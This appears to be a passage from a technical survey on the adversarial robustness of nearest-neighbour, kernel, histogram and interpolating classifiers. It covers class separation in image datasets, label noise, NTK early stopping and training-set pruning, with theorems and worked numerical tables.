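For k-NN, the only requirement is that k/n tends to zero. We again cover most of the distribution with small balls of radius γ, and suppose each has a probability of at least 1%. With n = 10,000, the expected number of training points in each ball is at least 100, and with high probability each ball holds at least 50. An input in one of these balls then has at least 50 training points within 2γ. If an adversary moves the input by a, those points are within a + 2γ of its new position, and so are the k nearest neighbours as long as k is at most 50.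 If γ is small enough that a + 2γ < b, the weight beyond b is exactly zero.

When a gap separates the classes, k need not grow with the sample size, so even 1-NN is r-consistent. There are no stray labels for an adversary to exploit, unlike in the earlier example with noisy labels.

A nearest-neighbour rule can fail completely if k stays a fixed share of n. If a class makes up 10% of the training set and k is 30% of n, at least two thirds of the votes at any point come from other classes, so the rule never predicts the smaller class.

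### Why some kernels pass and others fail

A kernel average gives some weight to every training point if its kernel never reaches zero, so the question is how fast the weight falls off. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved r-consistency on r-separated distributions when the bandwidth h tends to zero and

K(cu)/K(u) → 0 as u → ∞, for every c > 1.

Suppose an adversary has moved an input to distance v from its own class and cv from another. Each point of the other class then has K(cv/h)/K(v/h) times the weight of a point of the input's own class. As h shrinks, v/h grows to infinity and, under the condition, this ratio tends to zero. The other class may have many more training points, but the ratio of class sizes is bounded, so its total weight relative to the input's own class also tends to zero.

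For three common kernels the ratio is easy to work out:

- **Gaussian, K(u) = exp(−u²).** The ratio is exp(−(c² − 1)u²), which tends to zero very quickly.
- **Laplace, K(u) = exp(−u).** The ratio is exp(−(c − 1)u), which also tends to zero, but more slowly.
- **Inverse polynomial, K(u) = 1/(1 + u^p).** The ratio tends to c^(−p), which is not zero for any fixed power p.

The table gives the robustness radius of the input at −1 for each of the three kernels. The data follow the earlier two-input distribution (label 0 at −1 with probability 0.1, label 1 at 1 with probability 0.9), and the training set has the same proportions. A boundary midway between the inputs would give a radius of 1.

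| Bandwidth h | Gaussian | Laplace | Inverse quadratic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.863 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.890 | 0.493 |
| Limit as h → 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Laplace kernel eventually reaches the right boundary, but it needs a much smaller bandwidth than the Gaussian kernel. The inverse quadratic kernel never reaches it, as the earlier calculation showed. A higher power reduces the error but does not remove it. For p = 4, the limit is 0.73.

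The same thing happens with any kernel for which K(cu)/K(u) tends to a positive number q for some c > 1. If the far class is more than 1/q times as common as the near one, the classifier predicts the far class at points closer to the near class. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri left open exactly which kernels are r-consistent.

A kernel that stops decreasing beyond some distance does even worse. Consider K(u) = exp(−min(u, 2)²), a version of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's flattened kernel with a lower floor. It follows the Gaussian kernel up to u = 2 and then stays at 0.018. At −1, the total weights of the label-0 and label-1 points are proportional to 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016, so the rule correctly predicts label 0. But anywhere in the gap that is more than 2h from both inputs, all training points have equal weight, so label 1 has nine times the total weight of label 0 and the rule predicts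 label 1.

The prediction changes at a distance of 1.34h from −1, so the robustness radius there is 0.13 when h = 0.1 and falls to zero as h does. The rule has perfect accuracy, but its astuteness at r = 0.3 is 0.9 once h is below about 0.22. Shrinking the bandwidth, which normally makes a kernel average more local, makes the attack easier here.

A kernel that drops to exactly zero can leave the weights undefined in parts of the gap. For example, if the rule averages the labels of all training points within distance h and ignores the rest, then for small h some positions in the gap have no training points within h. The weights there are 0/0, so the rule has to fall back on a default label.

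### The histogram rule

Histogram rules have this problem too. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri studied a consistent version that starts with one large cube around the training data. It splits any cube whose number of training points exceeds a limit into 2^d equal parts, and repeats until no cube is over the limit. The limit grows with n, but more slowly than n. Each cube then predicts the majority label of its training points, and an empty cube predicts 0.

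In their example, label 1 is uniform on [0, 0.25), label 0 is uniform on (0.5, 1], and the two labels are equally common. The gap is 0.25, so the distribution is 0.1-separated. The rule splits [0, 1] at 0.5, then the left half at 0.25. This creates the cell [0.25, 0.5), which never receives a training point, so the rule always predicts 0 there.

An adversary with r = 0.1 can move any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into that cell. Those inputs are 40% of class 1 and 20% of all inputs, so astuteness is 0.8 no matter how much data the rule gets. If the default is changed to 1, the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 become vulnerable instead, and astuteness is 0.9. The 1-NN rule puts its boundary near 0.375, the middle of the gap, which protects the inputs on both sides.

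The theorem does not cover the histogram rule here because the weights in an empty cell can't sum to 1. Empty cells don't reduce accuracy, since inputs rarely land in them, but an adversary can move an input into one.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also compared the two rules on the half-moon dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents in the plane, each with its own label. The noiseless version is 0.1-separated. They allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 and used exact attacks, which find an adversarial example whenever one exists, so missed examples did not inflate the results. As the training set grew, the astuteness of 1-NN approached 1, while the histogram rule's approached 0.5.

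More data made the histogram easier to attack. The cells along the crescents became smaller, so the empty cells were closer to the inputs. Empty cells predict the default label, so moving an input into one causes an error only if the input's label differs from the default. This plausibly explains why about half of the inputs survived the attack.

### How large the gaps are in image data

These theorems matter in practice only if real classes have gaps between them. Yang and colleagues checked this on four image datasets often used to test robustness: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For every training and test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label, using pixel values from 0 to 1.

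| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half the smaller distance | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues described the separation as three to seven times the usual attack radius, but they compared the radius with the full distance between images. An r-separated distribution requires a distance above 2r, so the radius should be compared with half the distance. The gap is then 3.7 times as large as necessary for MNIST, 3.4 times for CIFAR-10, 18 times for Restricted ImageNet and only 1.5 times for SVHN.

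The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet also depend on removing a few images. Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 SVHN training images because one image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another pair of very similar images included a clear labelling mistake. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates, each with one copy labelled as a cat and the other as a dog, and two very noisy images.

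A single duplicate image with two different labels reduces the smallest distance between classes to zero, so strictly speaking neither original dataset is separated. But a handful of such images among tens of thousands changes astuteness by only a tiny fraction of a per cent.

Later measurements broadly agree. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found smallest ℓ∞ distances between training images of 0.737 for MNIST, 0.211 for CIFAR-10 and 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet. They also found distances of 0.369 for STL-10, another set of colour photographs, and 0.067 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Half the CIFAR-100 distance is 0.0335, barely above the usual perturbation radius of 0.031.

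Even that figure is doubtful. Park and colleagues also list a smallest distance of zero for CIFAR-100 in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which means that two identical images have different labels. Such images are at distance zero in every norm. Perhaps Park and colleagues left out duplicates for one measurement but not for the others.

*OCCAM* (2024) checked 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and found 4 duplicates with different labels. Otherwise, images from different classes were typically well separated. But *OCCAM* measured the distances between features that neural networks had extracted from the images. A small change to the pixels can move those features a long way, so a gap between features does not by itself protect against changes to pixels.

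### What a measured gap leaves open

The theorems require a gap between the classes across all inputs that could occur, but a dataset contains only some of those inputs. Adding images can shrink the smallest distance between the classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that any close pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets.

That argument is somewhat persuasive. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.062 (twice the usual attack radius) of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, the share of new images that close is probably below 0.03%. But these distances are only to the 50,000 training images, and the set of possible images is far larger.

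*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a more intuitive argument that natural image classes should be separated, since a very small change doesn't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. It adds that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that finding a classifier to tell them apart is computationally hard.

A stronger reason for caution is that two datasets still met the separation requirement when Yang and colleagues reassigned the labels at random. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still about twice the required 0.062. MNIST also passed, at 0.231 against a required 0.2, while SVHN and Restricted ImageNet failed.

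Yang and colleagues took the drop as evidence that the real classes are better separated than chance would make them. That is true for the closest pairs, but the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was almost the same with random labels (0.476) as with the real ones (0.479). Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a dataset can pass this test even if no classifier can label new images well. Much of the measured gap comes from images being far apart in ℓ∞ distance, whatever their labels.

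Yang and colleagues also trained neural networks on data that included the test images. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks classified at least 99.9% of test images correctly under attack, so standard networks can represent classifiers that are robust on these images. When the training data did not include the test images, the best result for CIFAR-10 in the same experiments was about 52%, so the training methods did not find such a classifier. Both results also bear on a wider dispute about whether robustness must reduce accuracy.

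For nearest neighbours that distance is very large. Park and colleagues pointed out that a gap between classes keeps an input far from examples of other classes but doesn't ensure that it is close to examples of its own. With ℓ∞ distance, 1-NN correctly labelled 78.9% of test images in MNIST, 21.2% in Restricted ImageNet, 18.2% in CIFAR-10 and 4.5% in CIFAR-100. These accuracies were measured without any attack, so astuteness cannot be higher.

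Park and colleagues proposed a second condition, clustering, alongside separation. If any two inputs with the same label are at most 2R apart, and inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart with r > R, then every input is closer to all training points of its own class than to any training point of another class, so 1-NN makes no mistakes. None of their datasets comes close to meeting this condition, because the largest ℓ∞ distance within a class was 1 in all of them, the maximum possible.

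However, the clustering condition is much stronger than necessary for 1-NN to work well. The half-moons are longer than the gap between them is wide, yet 1-NN classifies them almost perfectly because each new input has a training point of its own class close by. The low accuracies are therefore better evidence of the problem than the failure of the clustering condition is.

A gap between the classes does not by itself make a 1-NN rule accurate on new images. Von Luxburg and Bousquet's result implies that a 1-NN rule trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images labels all of them correctly, even after any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.106, which is more than three times the usual attack radius. But the same rule labels fewer than one in five new images correctly.

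## When labels are noisy: how many neighbours to average, and the cost of fitting every label

When a gap separates the classes, every training point close to an input shares its label. When η lies strictly between 0 and 1, both labels appear in every neighbourhood, and some training points have the minority label, the one less likely at that location. Averaging over enough neighbours outvotes these points, but a classifier that fits every label must reproduce their labels, and an adversary can exploit these points.

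### A fixed number of neighbours

Suppose η = 0.9 throughout a region. The 1-NN rule is fairly accurate there (82%) but easy to attack, as in the earlier example with η = 0.95. If 50 training points are within the adversary's reach, the chance that all 50 have label 1 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 10,000 training points spread evenly over the unit square, a disc of radius 0.04 contains about 50. With a million, a disc of radius 0.004 contains about 50.

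The same idea is behind the earlier theorem of Wang and colleagues that, for any fixed k, the robustness radius shrinks to zero where η is strictly between 0 and 1. For an input x and any small distance ε, the proof runs as follows:

1. Place m separate balls with their centres within ε of x, each with a positive probability of containing an input.
2. Once n is large enough, every ball very probably contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of each centre then lie in its own ball, so no two centres share a neighbour and their votes are independent.
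3. At any one centre, all k neighbours have label 0 with probability at least a^k, where a is the smallest value of 1 − η in the balls. The chance that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − a^k)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. The same reasoning works for label 1.
4. With high probability, then, the classifier predicts 0 at one centre and 1 at another. Whatever it predicts at x, a point with the other prediction lies within ε.

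The proof relies on k unanimous neighbours, but an adversary needs only a wrong majority. For k = 3 and η = 0.9, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Fifty separate groups of three all vote correctly with probability 0.972⁵⁰, or 24%. The adversary needs about 187 groups to succeed as reliably as with 50 single neighbours. The table gives results for larger k.

| k | Chance that one vote is wrong | Separate groups for a 99.5% chance of a wrong vote | Training points in those groups |
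|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 187 | 560 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 5,900 | 54,000 |
| 21 | 0.0000014 | 3.9 million | 82 million |

These figures somewhat overstate the adversary's difficulty, because overlapping groups offer extra chances. Still, the theorem has little practical relevance to k = 21 where η is 0.9, since few datasets have tens of millions of points around each input. It matters much more closer to the boundary, where η might be 0.6. There, a vote among 21 neighbours is wrong 17% of the time, and 28 groups are enough for the adversary.

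### Averaging enough labels

To be robust at x, k-NN must get the vote right at every point the adversary can reach. Wang and colleagues define a region where this is possible, the robust strict interior. An input x belongs to the interior of class 1 if, for every x′ within r of x,

η(x″) > 1/2 + Δ for all x″ in the smallest ball around x′ that has probability p.

The interior of class 0 has η(x″) < 1/2 − Δ instead. With p slightly above k/n, the ball around x′ contains the k nearest neighbours of x′. So the definition allows for the adversary's move, the spread of the neighbours and an error of up to Δ in their average label.

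In the earlier straight-crossing example, η(x) = 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/2 with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Take r = 0.05, Δ = 0.05 and p = 0.04. Then η exceeds 0.55 only above x = 0.6, the neighbours extend 0.02 to either side of x′, and the adversary can move the input by 0.05. The interior of class 1 therefore starts at 0.6 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.67. The Bayes rule is robust at this radius from x = 0.55 upwards, which is where the interior would start if p and Δ were both zero.

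Wang and colleagues proved that if k is at least of order √(d n log n)/Δ, then with high probability k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r throughout both interiors. As n grows, Δ and k/n can both shrink to zero. If η is suitably continuous, the interiors then expand to the region where the Bayes rule is robust, and the astuteness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes rule.

The proof relies on uniform convergence, which means that the label averages are accurate in all balls at once. A few dozen labels may be enough for one ball chosen in advance, but an adversary can search for the ball with the most misleading average. The result is possible because balls in d dimensions can pick out only about n^(d+1) different subsets of n points, far fewer than all 2^n subsets.

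Leaving out the constants and Δ, the required k is √(d n log n):

- For d = 2 and n = 2,000, the size of Wang and colleagues' half-moon training set, it is about 174, or 9% of the data.
- For d = 784 and n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, it is about 22,700, or 38% of the data. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the votes would come from other digits.

Dividing by Δ = 0.1 raises the numbers to about 1,740 and 227,000, and the second is nearly four times the size of the training set. Wang and colleagues considered such values too high for practical use, so they also designed a 1-NN rule that works on a pruned training set.

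### Between the two regimes

Wang and colleagues left open whether k has to grow this fast. It does not, because their bound on the error of a label average contains a factor √(k/n) that their condition on k replaces with 1. Keeping that factor lowers the required k from order √(d n log n)/Δ to order d log n/Δ².

A counting argument leads to the same answer. Once the positions of the training points are fixed, the average of k independent labels differs from its expected value by more than Δ with probability at most 2exp(−2kΔ²). There are only about n^(d+1) possible sets of neighbours, so once k is comfortably above (d + 1) log n/(2Δ²), all their averages are within Δ of their expected values with high probability.

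The number of neighbours k must grow at least as fast as log n. At η = 0.9, the chance that a majority of k labels is wrong falls roughly as exp(−0.51k), while the number of separate groups within any fixed distance is proportional to n/k. If k stays below about 2 log n, groups with a wrong majority keep appearing as n grows. For a million training points, the threshold is 27 neighbours at η = 0.9 and about 680 at η = 0.6.

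*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) states that the standard conditions for accuracy, that k tends to infinity and k/n to zero, do not guarantee a robust form of consistency, because with smaller k the averages are not precise enough. It introduces a tool called splitting numbers to supply the missing precision.

A logarithmic factor had already appeared in regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a label. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2017) proved that k-NN averages are accurate at every point of the support simultaneously once k is at least of order d log n, provided the input density has a positive lower bound. The error has two parts: the amount the true function can change over a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d), and a term of order √(d log n/k). Jiang assumes that the noise has the same distribution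 everywhere. Labels violate this assumption because their variance is η(1 − η), but the counting argument does not need it.

So the open range has closed in terms of growth in n, but the constants are still discouragingly large. For d = 2, n = 2,000 and 95% confidence, Jiang's theorem requires k to be above 74,000, far more than the number of training points. With Δ = 0.1, the counting argument requires about 1,140 neighbours in that case and about 430,000 for a dataset of MNIST's size. These conditions are only sufficient, so k-NN may well be robust with fewer neighbours, but these bounds don't prove it.

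### Fitting every label

The 1-NN rule interpolates, which means that it reproduces every training label, noise included. It pays for this in accuracy, but other interpolating rules do not. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied a version of k-NN that gives each neighbour the weight

(distance to the neighbour / distance to the (k+1)th neighbour)^(−a), with 0 < a < d/2.

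The weight grows without bound as x approaches a training point, so the rule reproduces that point's label at that point. A little further away, it behaves like an ordinary average. With a suitable k, its squared error in estimating η falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for β up to 1.

For example, with 10,000 training points spread evenly over the unit square, η = 0.9, k = 20 and a = 0.5, the 20 nearest neighbours of a point typically lie within 0.025. If a test point is near a minority-label training point, 18 of its other 19 neighbours might have label 1. Those 19 have an average weight of about 1.33, so the minority point determines the prediction only if its own weight exceeds about 23, which happens within roughly 0.00005 of it. The pockets around the roughly 1,000 minority-label points cover less than 0.001% of the square, so they hardly affect accuracy. But a disc of radius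 0.05 contains eight minority-label points on average, so an adversary with that radius can almost always reach one.

Belkin and colleagues also considered linear interpolation between training points, which divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones) with training points at the corners. In a regular simplex in ten dimensions with one minority-label corner, 1-NN predicts the minority label in 1/11 of the volume and linear interpolation in only 1/1,024. Under both rules, however, the minority region still extends to the midpoint of each edge from that corner.

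Their general theorem covers any interpolating classifier whose accuracy approaches that of the Bayes rule. If the inputs have a positive density on a bounded region and η is strictly between 0 and 1 there, the share of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule tends to zero. Yet for any chosen distance, once n is large enough, with high probability every point of the region lies within that distance of a point where the two disagree. The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls and shows that, for large enough n, each is likely to have a minority-label training point close by. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this explains why adversarial examples can be hard to find by random sampling but easy to find with a targeted search.

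More training data therefore makes an interpolating classifier easier to attack. For example, a classifier that predicts 1 everywhere in the square except exactly at the training points labelled 0 has accuracy 0.9 at every sample size. Its astuteness at r = 0.03, ignoring the edges of the square, is 0.87 with 100 training points, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 10,000. Every other interpolating classifier also predicts 0 at those points, so an adversary can exploit them in the same way.

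Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, put a number on the sample size. In their setting each input has one true label, and random noise flips each training label with probability q. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that cover the support. If

n ≥ (8N/q) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 in the unit square, N is 100. With 10% noise and δ = 0.05, the bound applies from about 66,000 training points.

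This guarantee is useless in high dimensions as it stands. For a cube with 784 dimensions and r = 0.2, N has more than 500 digits. Paleka and Sanyal proved that a bound covering all distributions and interpolating classifiers cannot be much better. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they constructed a classifier that fits about 1.01^d noisy labels, yet its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. At d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

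Real data may be more vulnerable than that because they are not spread evenly. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem also applies to any part of the distribution, with a proportionally smaller bound on the risk. If 20% of inputs lie in a cube with sides of length r, a single ℓ∞ ball covers them, and about 1,500 training points guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5% in any dimension. Neural networks trained on MNIST with artificially flipped labels also become fragile at ordinary sample sizes, which the covering argument cannot explain. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this partly to the kinds of function that training favours. They also found that human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than random flips at the same rate, so calculations based on random flips may be too pessimistic for real datasets.

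### The largest noise value within reach

For regression, the cost of interpolation is known more exactly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each training value is f(x_i) + ξ_i, where f is a β-smooth function and ξ_i is random noise. The adversary moves a test input x to the x′ within r that makes the squared difference between the estimate at x′ and f(x) as large as possible. If the estimate need not fit the training values, the lowest achievable worst-case error is of order

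r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

An estimate that must come within a tolerance τ of every training value has an additional error term. For each x, it is the expected value of

max over training points i within r of x of (|ξ_i| − τ)₊²,

averaged over x, where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The adversary simply moves the input to the training point with the largest noise value within reach. Peng and Yang also showed that an estimate can achieve this combined rate by taking the best non-interpolating estimate and changing it only at the training points. However cleverly an interpolating method fills in the space between training points, it can't avoid the extra term.

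The size of the term depends on n r^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within distance r of an input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the fit is exact. When n r^d is small, most inputs have no training point within r, and the extra error is of order n r^d. Once r is of order n^(−1/d), a typical input has at least one training point within r, and the error no longer converges to zero. When n r^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the error grows like log(n r^d) because the largest of many Gaussian noise values grows with their number, and an estimate of zero everywhere would give a smaller error.

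More data can do harm in regression too, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. At a fixed r, extra training points help a method that averages, but with a method that interpolates, they also put more and larger noise values within the adversary's reach.

With 10,000 training points, n^(−1/d) is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.01 in two and 0.4 in ten. Training points are further apart in higher dimensions, so fewer are within reach of a small perturbation. This may be partly why kernel machines that nearly interpolate can look robust in image experiments.

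If the fit is loose, with τ at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), the extra term is no larger than the error that any method has anyway. But the largest of n Gaussian noise values also grows like √(log n), so such an estimate hardly has to follow the noise. If τ grows more slowly, like a power of log n with exponent below 1/2, and r is at least of order n^(−1/d), the error falls more slowly than any power of n.

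Peng and Yang tested this in one dimension with f(x) = x³ − x on [−2, 2], noise of variance 0.5 and 80 training points. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to training values | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Does not interpolate | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, altered at training points | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, altered at training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
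| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives infinite weight at a training point, as do the weights Belkin and colleagues used. Without an attack, it is almost as accurate as the ordinary local polynomial, but at r = 0.05 its error is over five times as large. A simple calculation gives an error of about the right size. On average, two training points lie within 0.05 of an input, and the larger of two squared noise values averages 0.82. The 1-NN rule deteriorates less in relative terms only because it already copies one noise value without an attack, which accounts for most of its initial error of 0.534.

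The curse of sample size also appeared with the singular-kernel method. For another function, x + cos(3x), at r = 0.1, the method's error rose from 1.233 to 2.246 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, while the local polynomial's error fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the error on unperturbed inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the error under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. One dataset of 392 cars is weak evidence, but the pattern matches the theory.

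### Stopping before the noise is fitted

When a kernel machine is trained step by step, the training time determines how closely it fits the labels. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analysed this for the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide neural network changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, training the network with squared loss is equivalent to fitting a kernel machine with this fixed kernel.

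After training time t, the fitted values at the training points are

(I − exp(−tK/n)) Y,

where K is the table of kernel similarities between training points, Y is the list of training values and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training points. Training fits a pattern with eigenvalue λ to a share 1 − exp(−tλ/n). With n = 100 and t = 1,000, that share is nearly 100% for λ = 1 and only 1% for λ = 0.001. Broadly, smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and jagged ones have small eigenvalues. Stopping early therefore keeps the smooth part of the data and leaves out much of the noise.

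Hou and colleagues measure smoothness by an exponent s, which counts how many derivatives of the true function have finite average squared size. They proved that if s > d/2 and training stops at t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the worst-case error under attack is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

No method can achieve a better order. Standard training is enough for this result, with no adversarial examples in the training data.

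If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest RKHS norm among all those that fit every training value. Despite its small norm, this function passes through every noisy value, and with Gaussian noise its error under attack grows at least as fast as log(n r^d) whenever n r^d tends to infinity. The same lower bound holds at any finite training time above n^(6/d+1). In one dimension with s = 1 and 1,000 training points, the recommended stopping time is 100 and the theorem guarantees failure only from time 10²¹, so the theory does not settle what happens between those times.

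Simulations cover some of that range. Hou and colleagues computed the error over training time for artificial data in one and five dimensions and for medical data on the progression of diabetes. In each case the error under attack fell to a minimum and then rose, steeply in one dimension and levelling off at a higher value in the other two cases.

Changing the kernel does not necessarily solve the problem. Earlier work added a narrow spike to the kernel, which made interpolation consistent when inputs are not attacked. Hou and colleagues analysed a version whose spike has height n^(−1/5) and width n^(−3/d). With 1,000 training points in one dimension, the spike is 0.25 high and one billionth wide, while neighbouring points are about a thousandth apart. The estimate can then fit each noisy value with a spike that almost no random test input hits. But an adversary can move inputs onto the spikes,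 and the same logarithmic lower bound applies.

### From regression back to labels

Part of this theory applies directly to classification. In the unit-square example with η = 0.9, the share of inputs that have a minority-label training point within r is 1 − exp(−0.1π n r²), which for small r is proportional to n r^d with d = 2. But the error can't grow without limit as it does with Gaussian noise, because the loss for a classification error is at most 1. The tolerance τ also loses its meaning, since a score within any τ below 1/2 of a 0/1 label already reproduces that label, and a much larger τ imposes no useful constraint.

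Upper bounds need the most care, because a small squared error in estimating η does not guarantee a small classification error under attack. Suppose η = 0.505 throughout a region and an estimate of η oscillates rapidly between 0.495 and 0.515. Its squared error never exceeds 0.0001, even under attack. But the predicted label changes each time the estimate crosses 0.5, so an adversary can cause an error at every input in the region. A classifier that always predicts 1 would be wrong on only 49.5% of them.

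Zhang and colleagues identify these flips as the reason classification needs its own theory, and show that they call for more smoothing. The part of their bandwidth that depends on the attack is of order r^(1/(β+1)), compared with order r in regression. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The early-stopping result for the neural tangent kernel therefore guarantees a small squared error under attack, but not high astuteness when the sign of the estimate decides a label.

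## Removing training points to create a gap

Many training sets contain differently labelled points that lie close together, because some labels are noisy or because the classes touch. The 1-NN decision boundary passes between the two points of every such pair. One can delete training points until the remaining points of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart, and then classify as usual. The choice of points to delete determines which classifier the method approaches as the training set grows.

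### Robust 1-nearest neighbour

Wang and colleagues designed a rule that first identifies which training points are reliable. Let g be the gap the rule must create.

1. **Confident labels.** For each training point, average the labels of its k nearest training points, counting the point itself, with k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is more than Δ away from 1/2, the majority label becomes the point's confident label. Otherwise the point has none.
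2. **Protected points.** Protect a training point if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within g has that same confident label.
3. **The largest separated subset.** Keep as many training points as possible, including all the protected ones, so that any two with different labels are more than g apart.
4. **Classification.** Run 1-NN on the points that remain.

Step 3 always has a solution because any two protected points within g of each other have the same confident label, and each point's own label matches it.

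The number of neighbours k grows only with log n and does not depend on the dimension, because the vote has to be right only at the n training points, whereas for ordinary k-NN it has to be right at every point an adversary can move an input to. The formula can still give a large k. In their half-moon experiment, Wang and colleagues used n = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.45, which gives 157 neighbours. With Δ = 0.1 it gives 3,179, more than the whole training set. Setting Δ to 0.45 makes the test strict, since at least 95% of the neighbours have to agree.

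The accompanying theorem covers inputs that have enough training points within a small distance τ and around which one label is clearly more likely out to a distance of g + τ. At these inputs, it gives a robustness radius of at least g − 2τ with high probability. This bound appears to be about twice what the gap can guarantee. Suppose label 0 fills [−1, 0) and label 1 fills [0, 1], with two thirds of the inputs on the left, and let g = 0.2. Deleting the label-1 points between 0 and 0.2 opens the gap while removing the fewest points, and it puts the 1-NN boundary near 0.1. An input at 0.22 then has a robustness radius of about 0.12, while the theorem with τ = 0.01 gives at least 0.18. A gap of g guarantees about g/2 − τ, so protection at radius r needs a gap slightly above 2r.

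In tests from 2018, the rule withstood attacks better than ordinary 1-NN on the half-moons dataset and on a dataset of abalone measurements. On images of the digits 1 and 7, where training points are sparse for the dimension, it did slightly worse at small perturbation radii and better at large ones. These attacks were not exact, so the true robustness of all the methods may be lower.

### Adversarial pruning

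Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, proposed a simpler method called adversarial pruning. It skips the confident labels and keeps the largest subset of the training set in which points with different labels are more than 2r apart. Any classifier can then be trained on that subset.

Finding the subset is a graph problem. An edge joins every two training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart. The task is to delete as few points as possible while removing at least one endpoint of every edge, which is called the minimum vertex cover problem.

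The example has six points on a line and r = 0.5, so differently labelled points at most 1 apart are in conflict. The last three columns show the steps of Wang and colleagues with g = 1, Δ = 0.1 and only three neighbours (because the example is so small).

| Position | Label | In conflict with | Average of 3 nearest labels | Confident label | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0.33 | 0 | Yes |
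| 2 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| 2.6 | 1 | 2, 3.2 | 0.33 | 0 | No |
| 3.2 | 0 | 2.6, 4 | 0.67 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | – | 0.67 | 1 | Yes |

Before pruning, 1-NN changes its prediction at 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6. The conflicts 2–2.6 and 3.2–4 have no point in common, so pruning has to delete at least two points. Two are enough, but there are three ways to choose them:

- Deleting 2.6 and 3.2 puts the boundary at 3.
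- Deleting 2 and 3.2 puts it at 1.8.
- Deleting 2.6 and 4 puts it at 4.1.

Adversarial pruning does not distinguish between these choices, but the protected points rule out all except the first. Wang and colleagues added the protected points because they had noted that the largest separated subset is unstable even when n is large.

A matching is a set of conflicts in which no two share a point, and its size is a lower limit on the number of deletions needed. With two classes, every conflict joins a 0 to a 1, so by a classical theorem the size of the largest matching equals the minimum number of deletions. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds such a matching in time proportional to m√n, where m is the number of conflicts.

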